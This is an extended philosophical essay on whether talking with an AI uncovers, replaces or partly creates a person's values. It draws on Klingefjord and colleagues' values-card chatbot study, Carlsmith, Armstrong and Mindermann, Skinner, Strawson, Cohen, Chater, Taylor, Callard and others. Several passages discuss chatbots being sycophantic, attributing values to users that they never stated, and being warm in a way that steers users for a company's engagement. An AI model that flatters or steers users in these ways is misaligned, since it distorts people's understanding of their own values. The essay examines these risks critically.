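Both papers argue for a design without testing one. In *AI Companions for Philosophical Health*, De Miranda (2025) builds on the Socratic assistant and mentions Philai, a free chatbot that a philosophical counselling organisation launched in June 2025. He surveyed 288 people about their outlook on life but did not test whether talking to an AI clarified it.

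Klingefjord and colleagues ran a trial in 2024 with a GPT-4 chatbot. Participants chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT and said what should count in the reply. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The chatbot usually first asked what participants pay attention to when they choose by the value they had mentioned. If the answer was a rule, it could ask what good the rule protects. It could also ask for a story from the participant's own life or, failing that, about somebody they admired. It then checked that each thing on the resulting list mattered to the participant in itself, not just as a means to something else.

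A second prompt turned the list into a values card, which the participant could edit. Before showing anyone a new card, the system searched the cards it had already collected. If it classified one as expressing the same value, it showed the participant that card and asked how well the card captured what they cared about. In the last stage, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

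Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. Those who had begun with a slogan were as likely as the others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. The system merged similar cards into 85 distinct values, and 95% of participants felt that the merged version represented them well. When asked about their value's position relative to its neighbours, 89% agreed that it was fair. An appendix presents this last result as evidence that people endorsed a wiser value ahead of their own, but participants were asked only whether the position was fair.

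These figures are impressive for a fifteen-minute conversation, but they measure whether participants recognized themselves in a card. The 95% may mean that Americans share many values, or that people readily see themselves in a well-written card. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to show some participants a plausible card that did not come from their interview. In one of the paper's examples, a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity is likely to believe that the change clarified what had mattered "all along". Mara says the same about her own change, and the parent's belief is as ambiguous as hers.

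The paper reproduces one interview in full, with a Christian participant who opened by saying that life is sacred and abortion is murder. She then recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said that she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. By her own account, then, she had acquired this conviction. The card she received, "Religious Adherence", doesn't mention the sanctity of life. It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned; she had talked about being scared and worried. She said "Yes exactly", provided the card applied only to Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow another religion. The chatbot asked whether she would accept the card as it stood, and she said no. It then asked her to consider only her own dealings with ChatGPT. She said "Yes but only with fellow Christians",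 and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The conversation brought out things about her that were not apparent from her first message, but her acceptance of the card is weak evidence that its wording captured them.

### Whether one informed self could compare every life

Critics of full-information theories doubt that the ideal adviser could exist. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel asked how such a person would come to know what each possible life is like. Reading descriptions wouldn't be enough, because descriptions of some experiences mean little to people who haven't had them. She might live each life in turn, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who has already lived in a modern city can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who knows of no alternative. Sobel considered letting her forget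 each life before she starts the next and recover all the memories at the end. But it is unclear how she would respond to remembering so many lives at once, or why anyone should trust her judgment afterwards.

Connie Rosati developed a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). What a person can appreciate in a life depends on her character, so a cautious person and a reckless one would get different things out of a year at sea. Some lives call for characters that no single person could combine. Even if someone could take in all these points of view, she would be so changed that her original self could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should count as her own.

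These arguments are strong against a theory that defines a person's good by comparing every life she might lead. Mara only has to compare a job she has done for years with one she has watched other people do, and she could learn a good deal more about the second by standing in for her manager for a month. A defender of the view can give up the all-knowing adviser and still hold that some corrections, such as learning what the post involves, plainly improve her judgement. This makes the view more believable but leaves open how far the corrections should go.

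### Choosing among idealised selves

Carlsmith argues that deciding how to idealise a person is already a value judgement. He contrasts human beings with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a known place in its code. Anyone could read the robot's values there, and could make it more intelligent while checking that the line stayed the same. People have no such line. They have conflicting desires, habits and second thoughts, which idealisation is supposed to turn into a definite set of values. So nobody can choose a procedure by checking that it preserves the person's true values, because on this theory the procedure determines what those values are.

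Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, yet regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Reading it might give her insight or corrupt her, and afterwards she will say it gave her insight even if it corrupted her. More facts don't help, because she can know in advance exactly what the book will do to her and still not know whether reading it would make her better informed.

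A person could use her present attitudes to choose a procedure for reflection, but those attitudes may conflict, and it is unclear why her opinions about how to reflect should outrank everything else she cares about. If her idealised self chooses the procedure, the argument is circular, and many procedures would produce a self who approves of them. For example, if a process brainwashed her into loving paperclips, she could easily be grateful for it. Carlsmith concludes that people can consult these hypothetical selves as advisers but have to decide for themselves how much authority to give them, and that this decision partly makes them who they are.

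An AI that waits for Mara to calm down before asking what she wants has already taken a position on which of her feelings reflect her values. This choice of procedure is easy to miss because it looks like common sense. Most accounts of idealised reflection favour a calm state of mind, as Rawls's filter does, but Carlsmith asks why what a person thinks when calm should count for more than what they think when emotional. Calming down could dull not only Mara's hurt pride but also her pleasure in work that had gone well.

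### Why behaviour and simplicity do not settle it

An AI might avoid this problem by watching what Mara does and looking for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this cannot work on its own. They describe an agent with two components: a *reward function*, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the actions:

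planner(reward) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any reward whatever, some planner connects them. An observer who doesn't know how rational Mara is can't rule out any account of what she wants. Simplicity seems the obvious remedy, since most of these accounts are bizarre. But consider two of them:

She wants to refuse the promotion, and does what best serves her wants. She refuses.

She wants to accept the promotion, and does what worst serves her wants. She refuses.

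The second account reverses both the reward and the planner, and the reversals cancel out. It takes hardly any more information to specify, so a preference for simple explanations barely favours the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the account, and show that the result holds in any reasonable programming language. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest, for example that Mara wants nothing and merely acts. A believable account is probably more complicated, because it has to record her particular biases and their strength.

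The proof holds even if the observer knows everything Mara would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. Asking her wouldn't help either, because what she says is part of what she does. An observer who takes her at her word assumes that she reports her wants accurately, which is what's in doubt. The two versions of Mara's story are a milder form of the same problem, since they give her different wants and different degrees of good sense but lead to the same refusals.

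Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people have no values or that nobody can know them. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and errors, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. They also cite evidence that such judgements vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. When an AI tells Mara that she refused out of fear, it relies on such an assumption, and she can ask whether she shares it.

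### How much needs to be settled

Defenders of the uncovering view can accept most of this and still hold a weaker version of their view. Carlsmith grants that the many idealised versions of a person may agree on some things. He doubts that any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, and if none would, doing so would be a mistake for him, even though no single version determines what he should value. Similarly, some men are definitely bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to count as bald.

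On this approach, a claim about Mara's values is true if it holds under every reasonable way of idealising her, false if it holds under none, and otherwise unsettled. The claim that she would not take a title for work she is ashamed of is very likely true. She refused at once, her refusal fits her past, and it is hard to think of a fact that would change her mind without also changing her character. It may well also be true that craft and close ties matter more to her than she used to say. The claim that they matter most, and always did, is much less secure, because a reasonable idealisation that gave more weight to her fear of failing could put advancement first.

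So partial determinacy is enough for many ordinary discoveries, including the one that would help Mara most, that her old slogan was too simple. But it supports less than people tend to claim after such a conversation. It also depends on what counts as "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann would point out that this requires a normative assumption, and defenders can reply that nobody can judge what a friend really wants without one.

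### Whether a questioner can be neutral

The uncovering view fits most easily with a questioner who adds nothing, which is what the Socratic assistant was supposed to be. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a paper about AI advisers adapted to individual users, Lang (2025) doubts that either Socrates or an AI modelled on him could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions and objections each raises. An AI could choose its questions at random, but it would then be a poor Socratic questioner.

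Rogers was as careful as anyone not to influence his clients, but his own sessions suggest how hard that is. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed excerpts from one of Rogers's long and successful cases. He found that Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of remark than to others, and that the client made most of the favoured kinds more often as the therapy went on. Brandt's rule against rewards would exclude this kind of influence and much of what chatbots do. When the Christian participant said that she had matured in her faith, GPT-4 told her that part of what she valued seemed to be "the process of maturation and reflection", although she hadn't said so.

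Klingefjord and colleagues also built a view about values into the interview, one that may be right but isn't neutral. Under their definition, "Abortion is murder" is an ideological statement that may have a value behind it. Someone who considers the sanctity of life her deepest value might say that the interview had mistaken that value for a slogan and replaced it with a milder value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge another risk in the stories GPT-4 wrote, which presented each change of value as a gain in wisdom, and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people.

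A questioner who asks Mara only about work can still uncover a value she already held, just as a doctor who chooses where to press on a patient's abdomen can still find real pain. The choice of questions is a bigger problem for claims about how she ranks her values, because a value can be ranked only against the others it is compared with. The AI didn't ask about money, faith or where she wants to live in either version of her story, so even honest answers could not establish what matters to her most.

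## The view that reflection replaces one set of conditioned values with another

On the replacement view, better questions would not have helped Mara, because the AI rewarded one answer just as her parents had rewarded another. If the AI had also asked about money and faith, she would only have ended up with a longer list of conditioned values. Few philosophers have argued for exactly this conclusion about AI. The case for it combines older arguments about conditioning, free will, upbringing and evolution with a more recent claim that the mind has no hidden depths for reflection to reveal.

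### Skinner on control that only changes its source

The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by its consequences. He used the term "reinforcers" for consequences that make the action they follow more likely. Food reinforces whatever a hungry animal did to get it, and approval often works on people in the same way. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, argued that the environment always controls people in this way, so when one source of control is removed, another takes over. For example, a child who no longer needs parents' reminders to leave for school has learned to respond to clocks instead.

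Skinner applied this to Socrates, whose method several designers of AI for reflection have taken as their model. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions an uneducated slave boy about how to double a square. The boy agrees to each step of the proof, and Socrates concludes that he knew it all along. Skinner replied that the boy learned nothing, since there is no evidence that he could have gone through the proof by himself afterwards. Socrates compared himself to a midwife, who helps at a birth but has no part in the conception. Skinner thought this comparison explained the method's appeal, since the pupil gets the credit for the result and the questioner escapes blame if it turns out badly. He argued that a hint strengthens a response that was already weakly present, and that people notice the hint but overlook the history that made the response likely. In his view, even a therapist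 who only suggests a different job has exerted control, though it may be hard to detect.

Mara agreed to each step too, and then said she had known it all along. Skinner would not have accepted that her love of craft freed her from her parents. He held that people who work because they find their products reinforcing are under the "sensitive and powerful control of the products". Her relief and sense of recognition wouldn't have persuaded him either, because he thought people's feelings about control don't show what kind of control it is. He quoted Rousseau's advice that teachers should let a child believe he is always in control while they really control him.

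In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (1971) attacked this account of persuasion. He pointed out that if people persuade one another merely by mentioning attractive consequences, an argument should work just as well with its steps in random order. A doctor who explains that smoking will kill a patient may change the patient's behaviour, but a rational patient responds to the content of the argument. Skinner had tried to allow for this by describing reason-giving as explaining an action's consequences to someone who has learned from long experience to respond to words. Chomsky answered that this leaves out what makes a conclusion follow from its premises. He concluded that Skinner's thesis is false if "reinforcement" keeps its laboratory meaning, and empty if the word covers anything that influences people.

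The claim that the AI "rewarded" Mara's new answer can be read in the same two ways. It might mean that the AI's replies grew warmer whenever she mentioned craft, just as Truax found that Rogers responded more warmly to some of his client's remarks than to others. Someone could check the transcript for this pattern, and finding it would be a reason for suspicion. Or the claim might mean only that the AI's questions affected what she said, which happens in any worthwhile conversation.

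### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson has an argument that doesn't depend on any theory of conditioning. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, because they do it on account of how they are, and nobody can be ultimately responsible for that. Applied to values, his argument runs as follows:

1. To choose a value for reasons, a person must already have standards to choose by, such as earlier values, preferences or ideals.
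2. She is ultimately responsible for the value she chooses only if she is ultimately responsible for those standards.
3. She is ultimately responsible for the standards only if she chose them, consciously and for reasons.
4. To choose them, she needed still earlier standards, and the same conditions apply to those.
5. Nobody can complete an infinite series of such choices.
6. So nobody is ultimately responsible for their values.

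It makes no difference whether the laws of nature fix everything in advance. If some of Mara's choices were partly random, she would be lucky or unlucky in how they turned out, but no more responsible for them.

In the craft version of her story, Mara judged the AI's question about the senior title by her shame at poor work. She may have learned that shame from a teacher who handed back careless essays, or from the same parents whose praise made her ambitious. She could ask whether the shame is a good standard, but only by relying on another standard she didn't choose. In the advancement version, she relied on a dislike of giving in to fear, which also came from her past. So in both versions, earlier influences shaped how she assessed the AI's suggestion.

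Strawson's conclusion is about *ultimate* responsibility, the kind that would make sense of the idea that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. He grants that people can change themselves. His conclusion supports the replacement view only if we add that a value is a person's own only when she is ultimately responsible for it. Compatibilists, who believe people can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do, would reject that addition. Strawson replies that they have changed the subject, because ordinary people mean something stronger by responsibility. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that parts of ordinary thought support the demand for self-creation while other parts contradict it. Whatever people mean by responsibility, they rarely demand self-creation before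 calling a value someone's own. For example, a woman who got her love of music from her mother usually still thinks of it as her own.

The forum post *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* makes a compatibilist argument to an AI. Its author had asked the chatbot Claude about a document describing the character its developer wanted it to have. Claude replied that it couldn't tell whether its endorsement of those values was a product of training. The author answered that nothing can control its own origin, and that an agent is autonomous if its values are coherent, endorsed on reflection and effective in guiding what it does. Claude said that this helped, but that is weak evidence for the argument because chatbots readily agree with people. Endorsement is also less reassuring when it may have come from the very influence in question. But the post is right that outside origins can't be what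 makes a value borrowed, because every value has them.

The regress also fits the replacement view less well than it seems to. Its opening premise is that people choose new values by standards they already have. If so, Mara's love of craft comes partly from her own earlier shame at poor work, and the AI only gave her an occasion to apply the standard behind that shame. This is a reason to deny that her new values are *only* the product of a different influence.

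### Accidents of upbringing and evolution

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, asked how he could keep believing in equality when he knew the belief came from his upbringing. In the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he imagines identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. When they meet at twenty, they have already heard each other's arguments, but each realises that if they had been swapped as babies, she would almost certainly hold her sister's beliefs.

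Cohen's point covers beliefs that people have examined carefully, as well as those they took from their parents without question. One of his examples is a technical doctrine he had studied himself. In 1961 he chose to do graduate work at Oxford rather than Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. Oxford philosophers distinguished statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from statements whose truth also depends on the world. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, rejected this distinction. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments and decided that they failed, but he thought he would probably have accepted them if he had gone to Harvard.

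Cohen argued that a person lacks good reason for a belief if she can't justifiably think her grounds are better than those of people who believe the opposite. Many people can see that they hold one belief and not its rival because of their upbringing rather than better grounds, so their beliefs look irrational. This doesn't apply to someone who grew up believing that the earth is round, because he can point to overwhelming evidence. Cohen wasn't sure that the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it.

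The two versions of Mara are like the twins, except that they diverged over an afternoon rather than a childhood. Each can see that she would have reached the other's conclusion if the AI had asked her the other's questions. Neither can easily claim to have better grounds, because one remembered her love of craft and the other remembered her fear, and both memories may be accurate.

The twins, though, contradict each other about God and the Church, so they can't both be right, while two people can care about different things without contradicting each other. The two Maras disagree about the reasons for the refusals and what mattered most to her before the session, and Cohen's argument gives each of them a reason to be less sure of her account. But it gives neither of them much reason to stop caring about craft or advancement from now on.

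In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, a reply that borrows Cohen's title, Boot separates what caused someone to adopt a belief from what sustains it now. Upbringing may explain why a person first believed something, but if she has since examined it, her reasons may explain why she still does. Boot adds that Cohen's argument requires reflective believers to concede that their grounds are no better than their rivals', which they don't usually do. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) also treats this comparison of grounds as decisive. If Cohen thinks the Harvard philosophers' reasons are as weighty as his own, that should immediately undermine his belief, but he has to compare the reasons first.

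Boot concedes, however, that upbringing also influences how people reflect. He concludes that it is irrational to have no doubt about a belief acquired in this way. That seems about right for Mara. She can also test her answer, as Cohen's twins mostly cannot, by having the other conversation the next day and seeing whether she still gives the same answer.

Sharon Street extends the argument from upbringing to the human species in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection favoured creatures that valued their own survival, cared for their children and helped those who had helped them. Creatures with a different evolutionary history would probably value different things. Reflection can't filter this influence out, because people assess some of their values by relying on other values, which natural selection also influenced.

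Street argues against realism, the theory that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes to them. If realism were true, it would be a remarkable coincidence for natural selection to have led people to value the right things. She concludes that people should give up realism, but not their values. On her account, what is valuable for Mara depends on what Mara values, so evolution doesn't make Mara's love of craft any less her own. But Mara also has no independent standard of what is worth caring about by which to check whether the AI had improved her.

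### Whether there are hidden depths to report

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and values. He says the brain improvises these when somebody asks for them, and people mistake the improvisation for a report of what was already there. He compares real people with Anna Karenina. Readers can argue about why she threw herself under the train, but they can't discover any further truth about her motives, because Tolstoy made her up. Chater thinks people make much the same mistake when they look for the hidden truth about their own motives.

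Part of Chater's evidence comes from vision. People feel that they see a whole room in colour and detail at once, although their eyes take in only a small area sharply at any moment. When they wonder about part of the room, they look at it, and the detail seems to have been in view all along. Chater thinks the same thing happens when people look inward. He also cites experiments on choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choices they didn't make.

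If he is right, Mara's "always did" is an invention that feels like a memory. That counts against the view that values are stored items, but less against dispositional accounts of hidden value, because a disposition to refuse shameful work need not exist as a stored sentence. The comparison with vision also has a limit that helps the uncovering view. People who look at the corner of a room usually see it correctly because the room is there. Similarly, Mara's past choices really happened, so they can make some improvised accounts of her more accurate than others.

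Chater's thesis is also a problem for the replacement view. If Mara had no stored ranking of values before the conversation, the AI had nothing to replace. Chater still thinks people develop a recognisable character over the years, because each improvisation draws on earlier ones, much as a judge follows precedent. His account is closer to the articulation view.

### Whether any way of reflecting is the right one

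Some participants in online discussions about AI and ethics have a similar doubt about the procedure of reflection. They accept that learning facts helps people get what they want, and that comparing two possible outcomes in detail is useful. But they don't think there is any canonical way to reflect on whether one really values happiness or really cares about the suffering of animals. They argue that many procedures could be free of deception and ulterior motives and still lead to different values, so at some point somebody has to make an arbitrary choice.

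The earlier evidence supports much of this view. In Freivogel's simulations, the outcome depended on the starting point and the weights, and Carlsmith argued that nobody can choose a way of idealising people without relying on values. Others in the same discussions reply that reading, working through one's experiences and talking to thoughtful people can bring insights a person would never otherwise have had. That is surely true, but a defender of the replacement view can agree that reflection has effects and still deny that those effects are discoveries.

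A more telling point is that a choice can have several good answers without being arbitrary. There is no canonical way to learn Spanish, but some methods work and others don't. Mara can likewise use standards she already accepts to reject some ways of reflecting, such as a conversation that conceals what the senior post involves. Arbitrariness is a problem only in choosing among the procedures that remain. These may well include the two sessions in her story, since both asked about real events and each added one fair but selective hard case. But a longer session that included both cases would be better than either, and she could see that without a canonical method.

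### Where the argument proves too much

Together, these arguments apply to every value anyone has ever held. As the philosopher Amia Srinivasan remarks in *The Archimedean Urge*, people believe everything they do because of contingent facts about themselves, beginning with the fact that they exist. If contingent causes are enough to make a value foreign, then Mara's ambition was never hers, and the same is true of her fear, her love of craft and whatever she would have valued if she had never spoken to an AI. Saying that the AI "only replaced" her values then means very little, because "only" implies that a better outcome was possible, and on this account none was possible for anyone.

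Showing that a belief has a cause doesn't by itself discredit it. Roger White makes this point in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), a paper about dismissing beliefs by citing where they came from. He remembers that a friend's new baby is called Owen, and this memory both causes him to believe that the baby is a boy and gives him a good reason to believe it. To undermine a belief by its origin, a critic normally has to add something, such as evidence that people who form beliefs in that way are often wrong. Mara's parents rewarded ambition whether or not it suited her, which is a real reason to doubt her ambition. Someone who doubts the AI's influence needs an equally specific reason.

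The critic's own concern also has causes. Anyone troubled that an AI has replaced Mara's values presumably thinks people should live by values of their own. Most people who think so got the idea from parents, teachers or books, in societies that admire independence. If such an origin were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit the value of authenticity too.

A defender of the replacement view can say that he borrows the ideal of authenticity only to show that those who believe in it can't satisfy it. This is a fair way to argue and doesn't commit him to the ideal. He can also accept that nobody's values are their own. Strawson takes a comparably drastic view of responsibility. In an interview in *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, he says that philosophers can prove with complete certainty that ultimate moral responsibility is impossible, and adds that he can't really accept it himself.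 A conclusion can be true even if nobody manages to live by it. But if nobody's values are their own, Mara had none of her own for the AI to take away, so a defender who accepts this conclusion gives up any complaint against the AI in particular.

### Whether the new values have a better title

A more modest version of the view avoids most of these problems. On this version, no one has shown that Mara's new values are any more her own than her old ones were. Both sets have causes she didn't choose, both felt like her own when she stated them, and both times she relied on standards that other people had helped to form. So her having reflected and approved of the result doesn't by itself show that her new values are more authentic.

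The modest version of this view allows that evidence can support a change in values. If Mara believed that senior managers spend their days on interesting problems, and learns that they spend them in budget meetings, the resulting change in her values has support that her parents' praise never provided. Her new ranking would also gain support if she still reached it after a session that argued the opposite case. The modest version therefore puts the burden of proof on the person who claims a discovery, who can sometimes meet it. Nobody has yet met it for the claim that craft and close ties matter *most* to Mara.

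But this argument gives the old values no better claim to authenticity than the new ones. A friend who heard about Mara's session couldn't use the argument to tell her to go back to wanting promotion. He would need to point to something wrong with the way the AI influenced her.

### Which premises single out AI

The premises about causes, unchosen standards and conclusions that might have been different apply as much to a talk with a grandmother as to one with a chatbot. To object to the AI in particular, a critic needs factual premises about how it influences people. Skinner is more useful here than Strawson because he thought some kinds of control were worse than others. He wanted people to be free from certain kinds, above all those whose harmful consequences arrive late.

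One of Skinner's examples is the simulated affection that experts urge on parents and teachers, which he called counterfeit. He put flattery in the same class. A friend's warmth usually comes with other things, such as help when one is ill. If a chatbot is equally warm towards everyone, its warmth may strengthen whatever Mara happens to say without being a sign that any such help will follow. A critic who makes this charge has to show that the system behaves this way.

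The visibility and strength of an influence also matter. Skinner observed that people object to changing minds when the two sides are unevenly matched, or when one side can't see what the other is doing and so can't resist it. Mara knows roughly what her parents wanted for her and why. She probably knows much less about why a model asked about her fear rather than her craft, and its developers may not know either. Still, a grandmother's influence can be subtle too, and a chatbot can explain what it is trying to do if asked, though its explanation may be inaccurate.

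It also matters who arranges the influence. *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 9*, the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page of quotations from the book, includes Skinner's advice to look past the controller to the conditions under which the controller acts. For a chatbot, those conditions include what its developer trains it to do and how the company earns money. A company that profits from long conversations has a reason to keep Mara talking that her parents did not have. The page also quotes Skinner's remark that the pigeon in an experiment controls the scientist too. Users similarly influence chatbots when developers train them on people's ratings, which can make the chatbots sycophantic. A sycophantic AI might restate Mara's old answer in better prose without replacing any of her values.

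Many people also talk to the same model. Parents, teachers and friends tend to push a person toward different values, and their disagreements help her notice each influence. If many people took their hard cases and new wordings from the same few systems, they would have fewer such disagreements to learn from. Neither the regress nor Cohen's argument implies that this is happening.

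## The view that reflection partly makes the values it seems to find

According to the articulation view, Mara started with something real but unfinished, and finding words for it helped turn it into a value. The uncovering and replacement views both assume instead that the value she ended up with was complete before she accepted it, whether it came from her own past or from the AI. Anyone who holds the articulation view has to explain how Mara could help make a value and still be wrong about it.

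### Taylor on finding the words

Charles Taylor, whose account of values Klingefjord and colleagues built into their chatbot, distinguishes two ways of judging one's own desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates them with someone on a beach. She picks vanilla or strawberry ice cream because she feels like it, and she can switch tomorrow without explanation. But if a child is drowning, she thinks saving the child is worthier than finishing the ice cream, and she would be alarmed to find she no longer cared. Taylor calls this second kind of judgement *strong evaluation*. Mara's shame at poor work probably belongs here, since she would think less of herself if it stopped bothering her.

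In "What Is Human Agency?" (1985), Taylor argued that the words people find for such things help shape them as well as describe them. Calling a table brown doesn't change the table, but when Mara says that what bothered her about the promotion was having to sign off careless work, her vague unease becomes an objection. She may then start to notice carelessness elsewhere and mind it more. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* connects this claim with his theory of language, and adds that expressing an emotion may change how people feel about themselves.

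Taylor still thought that a wording has to be faithful to a person's largely inarticulate sense of what matters most, so it can be more or less accurate, or more or less self-deceiving. Unlike a mistaken description of a table, a mistaken wording also distorts what it describes, which here is the person's feelings.

On this account, Mara was uneasy before she reflected with the AI, but her unease didn't yet amount to a ranking of craft above advancement, so she can't simply have found that ranking in it. Much depends on what "faithful" means, which Taylor doesn't make very explicit. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that he leaves the notion of articulation "woefully under-articulated".

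### Moran on making up one's mind

Richard Moran reaches a similar position with a different argument in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), which builds on an observation by Gareth Evans. Someone who wonders whether they believe there will be a third world war thinks about world politics rather than inspecting their own mind. Moran extends this to other attitudes that people hold for reasons. On this view, to settle whether she values craft, Mara should consider what careful work does for the people who use it and whether it deserves the hours it takes. When she reaches a conclusion, she is making up her mind rather than reporting a value already stored inside her.

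Moran contrasts this with a patient whose analyst convinces her, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. She may accept this and yet, when she considers whether that person betrayed her, find that she doesn't think so. She knows about her feeling much as she might know about somebody else's. An AI that tells Mara "your refusals show that you value craft" offers her this sort of knowledge. If it asks her whether craft is worth putting ahead of a promotion, it leaves her to make up her mind.

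So Moran also rejects the choice between finding values and replacing them. On his view, looking inward for a finished value is looking in the wrong place, and an AI can offer Mara considerations but can't draw her conclusions for her. He differs from Taylor in holding that a new description doesn't change an attitude by itself. The phrase "sign off careless work" would change Mara's attitude only if she came to believe that the post involved doing this and that doing it was bad.

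His account is less helpful about ranking and about the past. People can judge that something is worth valuing without valuing it themselves. Mara may think marine biology is worth devoting a life to and still feel no pull towards it. Even if she makes up her mind well about craft this afternoon, the claim that she "always did" put it first is about her past, so she needs evidence for it.

### How people come to have new values

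Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who are trying to acquire a new value. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which currently bores her. She could listen just to get a good grade, a reason she already understands, but she also hopes to hear what music lovers hear, and she can't yet say what that is. Callard calls reasons like this *proleptic* and says, in a passage Lang quotes, that they have a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now" and another that only her later self will see fully.

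Mara might ask an older colleague to go through her work with her, partly for his praise and partly because he seems to see something in good work that she doesn't. If she comes to see it too, she will have gained a value she didn't already have, but he won't have installed it in her. Callard says a mentor can't "implant a love of music", although an aspirant needs other people's help.

This gives Callard a reply to Galen Strawson's regress, in which every choice of a value relies on an earlier standard. An aspirant judges her present grasp of music by the better grasp she is working towards, not by an earlier standard. Strawson could still ask why she began, and her answer wouldn't make her ultimately responsible for herself. The account also fits some people who will be disappointed, such as a cult recruit who trusts that the teachings will make sense later. But it describes a way of gaining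 a value that is neither deduction from old values nor simple conditioning. This process usually takes months or years, so a forty-minute conversation could start it but is unlikely to complete it.

L. A. Paul is less optimistic about choosing new values sensibly. Her *Transformative Experience* (2014) imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all recommend it, but they are vampires now, with vampires' tastes. She thinks having a first child is similar in two ways: people can't know what it is like until they do it, and doing it changes what they care about. The usual way to weigh a choice is:

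expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × how much the person would value it)

Paul argues that the person can't fill in the last term beforehand, because it depends on an experience and preferences she doesn't have yet. Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. If running a department would change Mara in this way, no question from an AI could reveal how much she would value it, and a trial month would teach her more. Callard objects that Paul treats a gradual process as a single decision, since most people who want children spend years growing into the idea.

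Even full knowledge might not settle the matter. Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose Mara knows both jobs well and can't rank them. She then learns that the senior post pays £500 a year more than she thought. If the two jobs had been exactly equal, the extra money would make the senior post better. If it still isn't better, Chang says the jobs are *on a par*. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, by contrast, any small advantage would break the tie between craft and advancement.

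Chang holds that people can create reasons in such cases by committing themselves. By committing to craft, Mara gives herself a new reason to choose it. This power applies only when the reasons on each side don't settle the choice, so she couldn't use it to justify taking a title for work she is ashamed of. Sceptics ask why a reason she created by committing wouldn't vanish as soon as she changed her mind. If Chang is right, though, "craft matters most to me" can become true because Mara commits to it, and it would then be a mistake to say that it had always been true.

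### An adviser that must choose between old values and new ones

Lang examines what these changes would mean for an AI adviser tailored to one user. The adviser he imagines uses questionnaires, interviews and perhaps the user's online activity to build two models: a "digital duplicate" of the user at present, and a projection of the user's aspirational self, the person they wish to be. When a host offers the user a meat dish, for example, the adviser compares the two models and gives the answer most likely to bring the user closer to the aspirational self, who may be a strict vegetarian.

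The user may reply that they don't recognise themselves in that picture. Lang gives three possible explanations: the models were wrong from the start, the user's values have changed, or the models are right and the user is denying them. Such denial comes from self-ignorance or *akrasia* (weakness of will), as when someone finds a principle hard to live by and decides that it was never a good one. It is difficult to tell these cases apart, and so to choose which version of the user to follow. Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values the user now claims to hold.

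Suppose Mara's adviser records on the first day that she values advancement most and wants to be a senior manager. A month later, she says craft and close ties matter more, just as her employer offers her a third promotion.

An adviser that holds her to the goal she had when she signed up treats this as a lapse, reminds her of the goal and urges her to accept. If she is afraid of failing, a good friend might do the same. But if she only put advancement first because her parents praised it, the adviser is imposing their ranking on her. The goal it holds her to also depends on when she happened to sign up.

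An adviser that follows each change in what she says she wants rewrites its picture of her and helps her draft a refusal. Two weeks later, she is hurt to see a less able colleague in the post and says she wants to advance after all, so the adviser rewrites the picture again. It never holds her to something her parents wanted, but it doesn't help her work out whether she has changed her mind or is having a bad week.

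Osler gives two examples of why neither policy is right for everyone. A record of past moods could remind someone with recurring depression that these periods have passed before. But someone who has been depressed for years, and has kept every diary and drawing, may find it harder to form a new story about being content.

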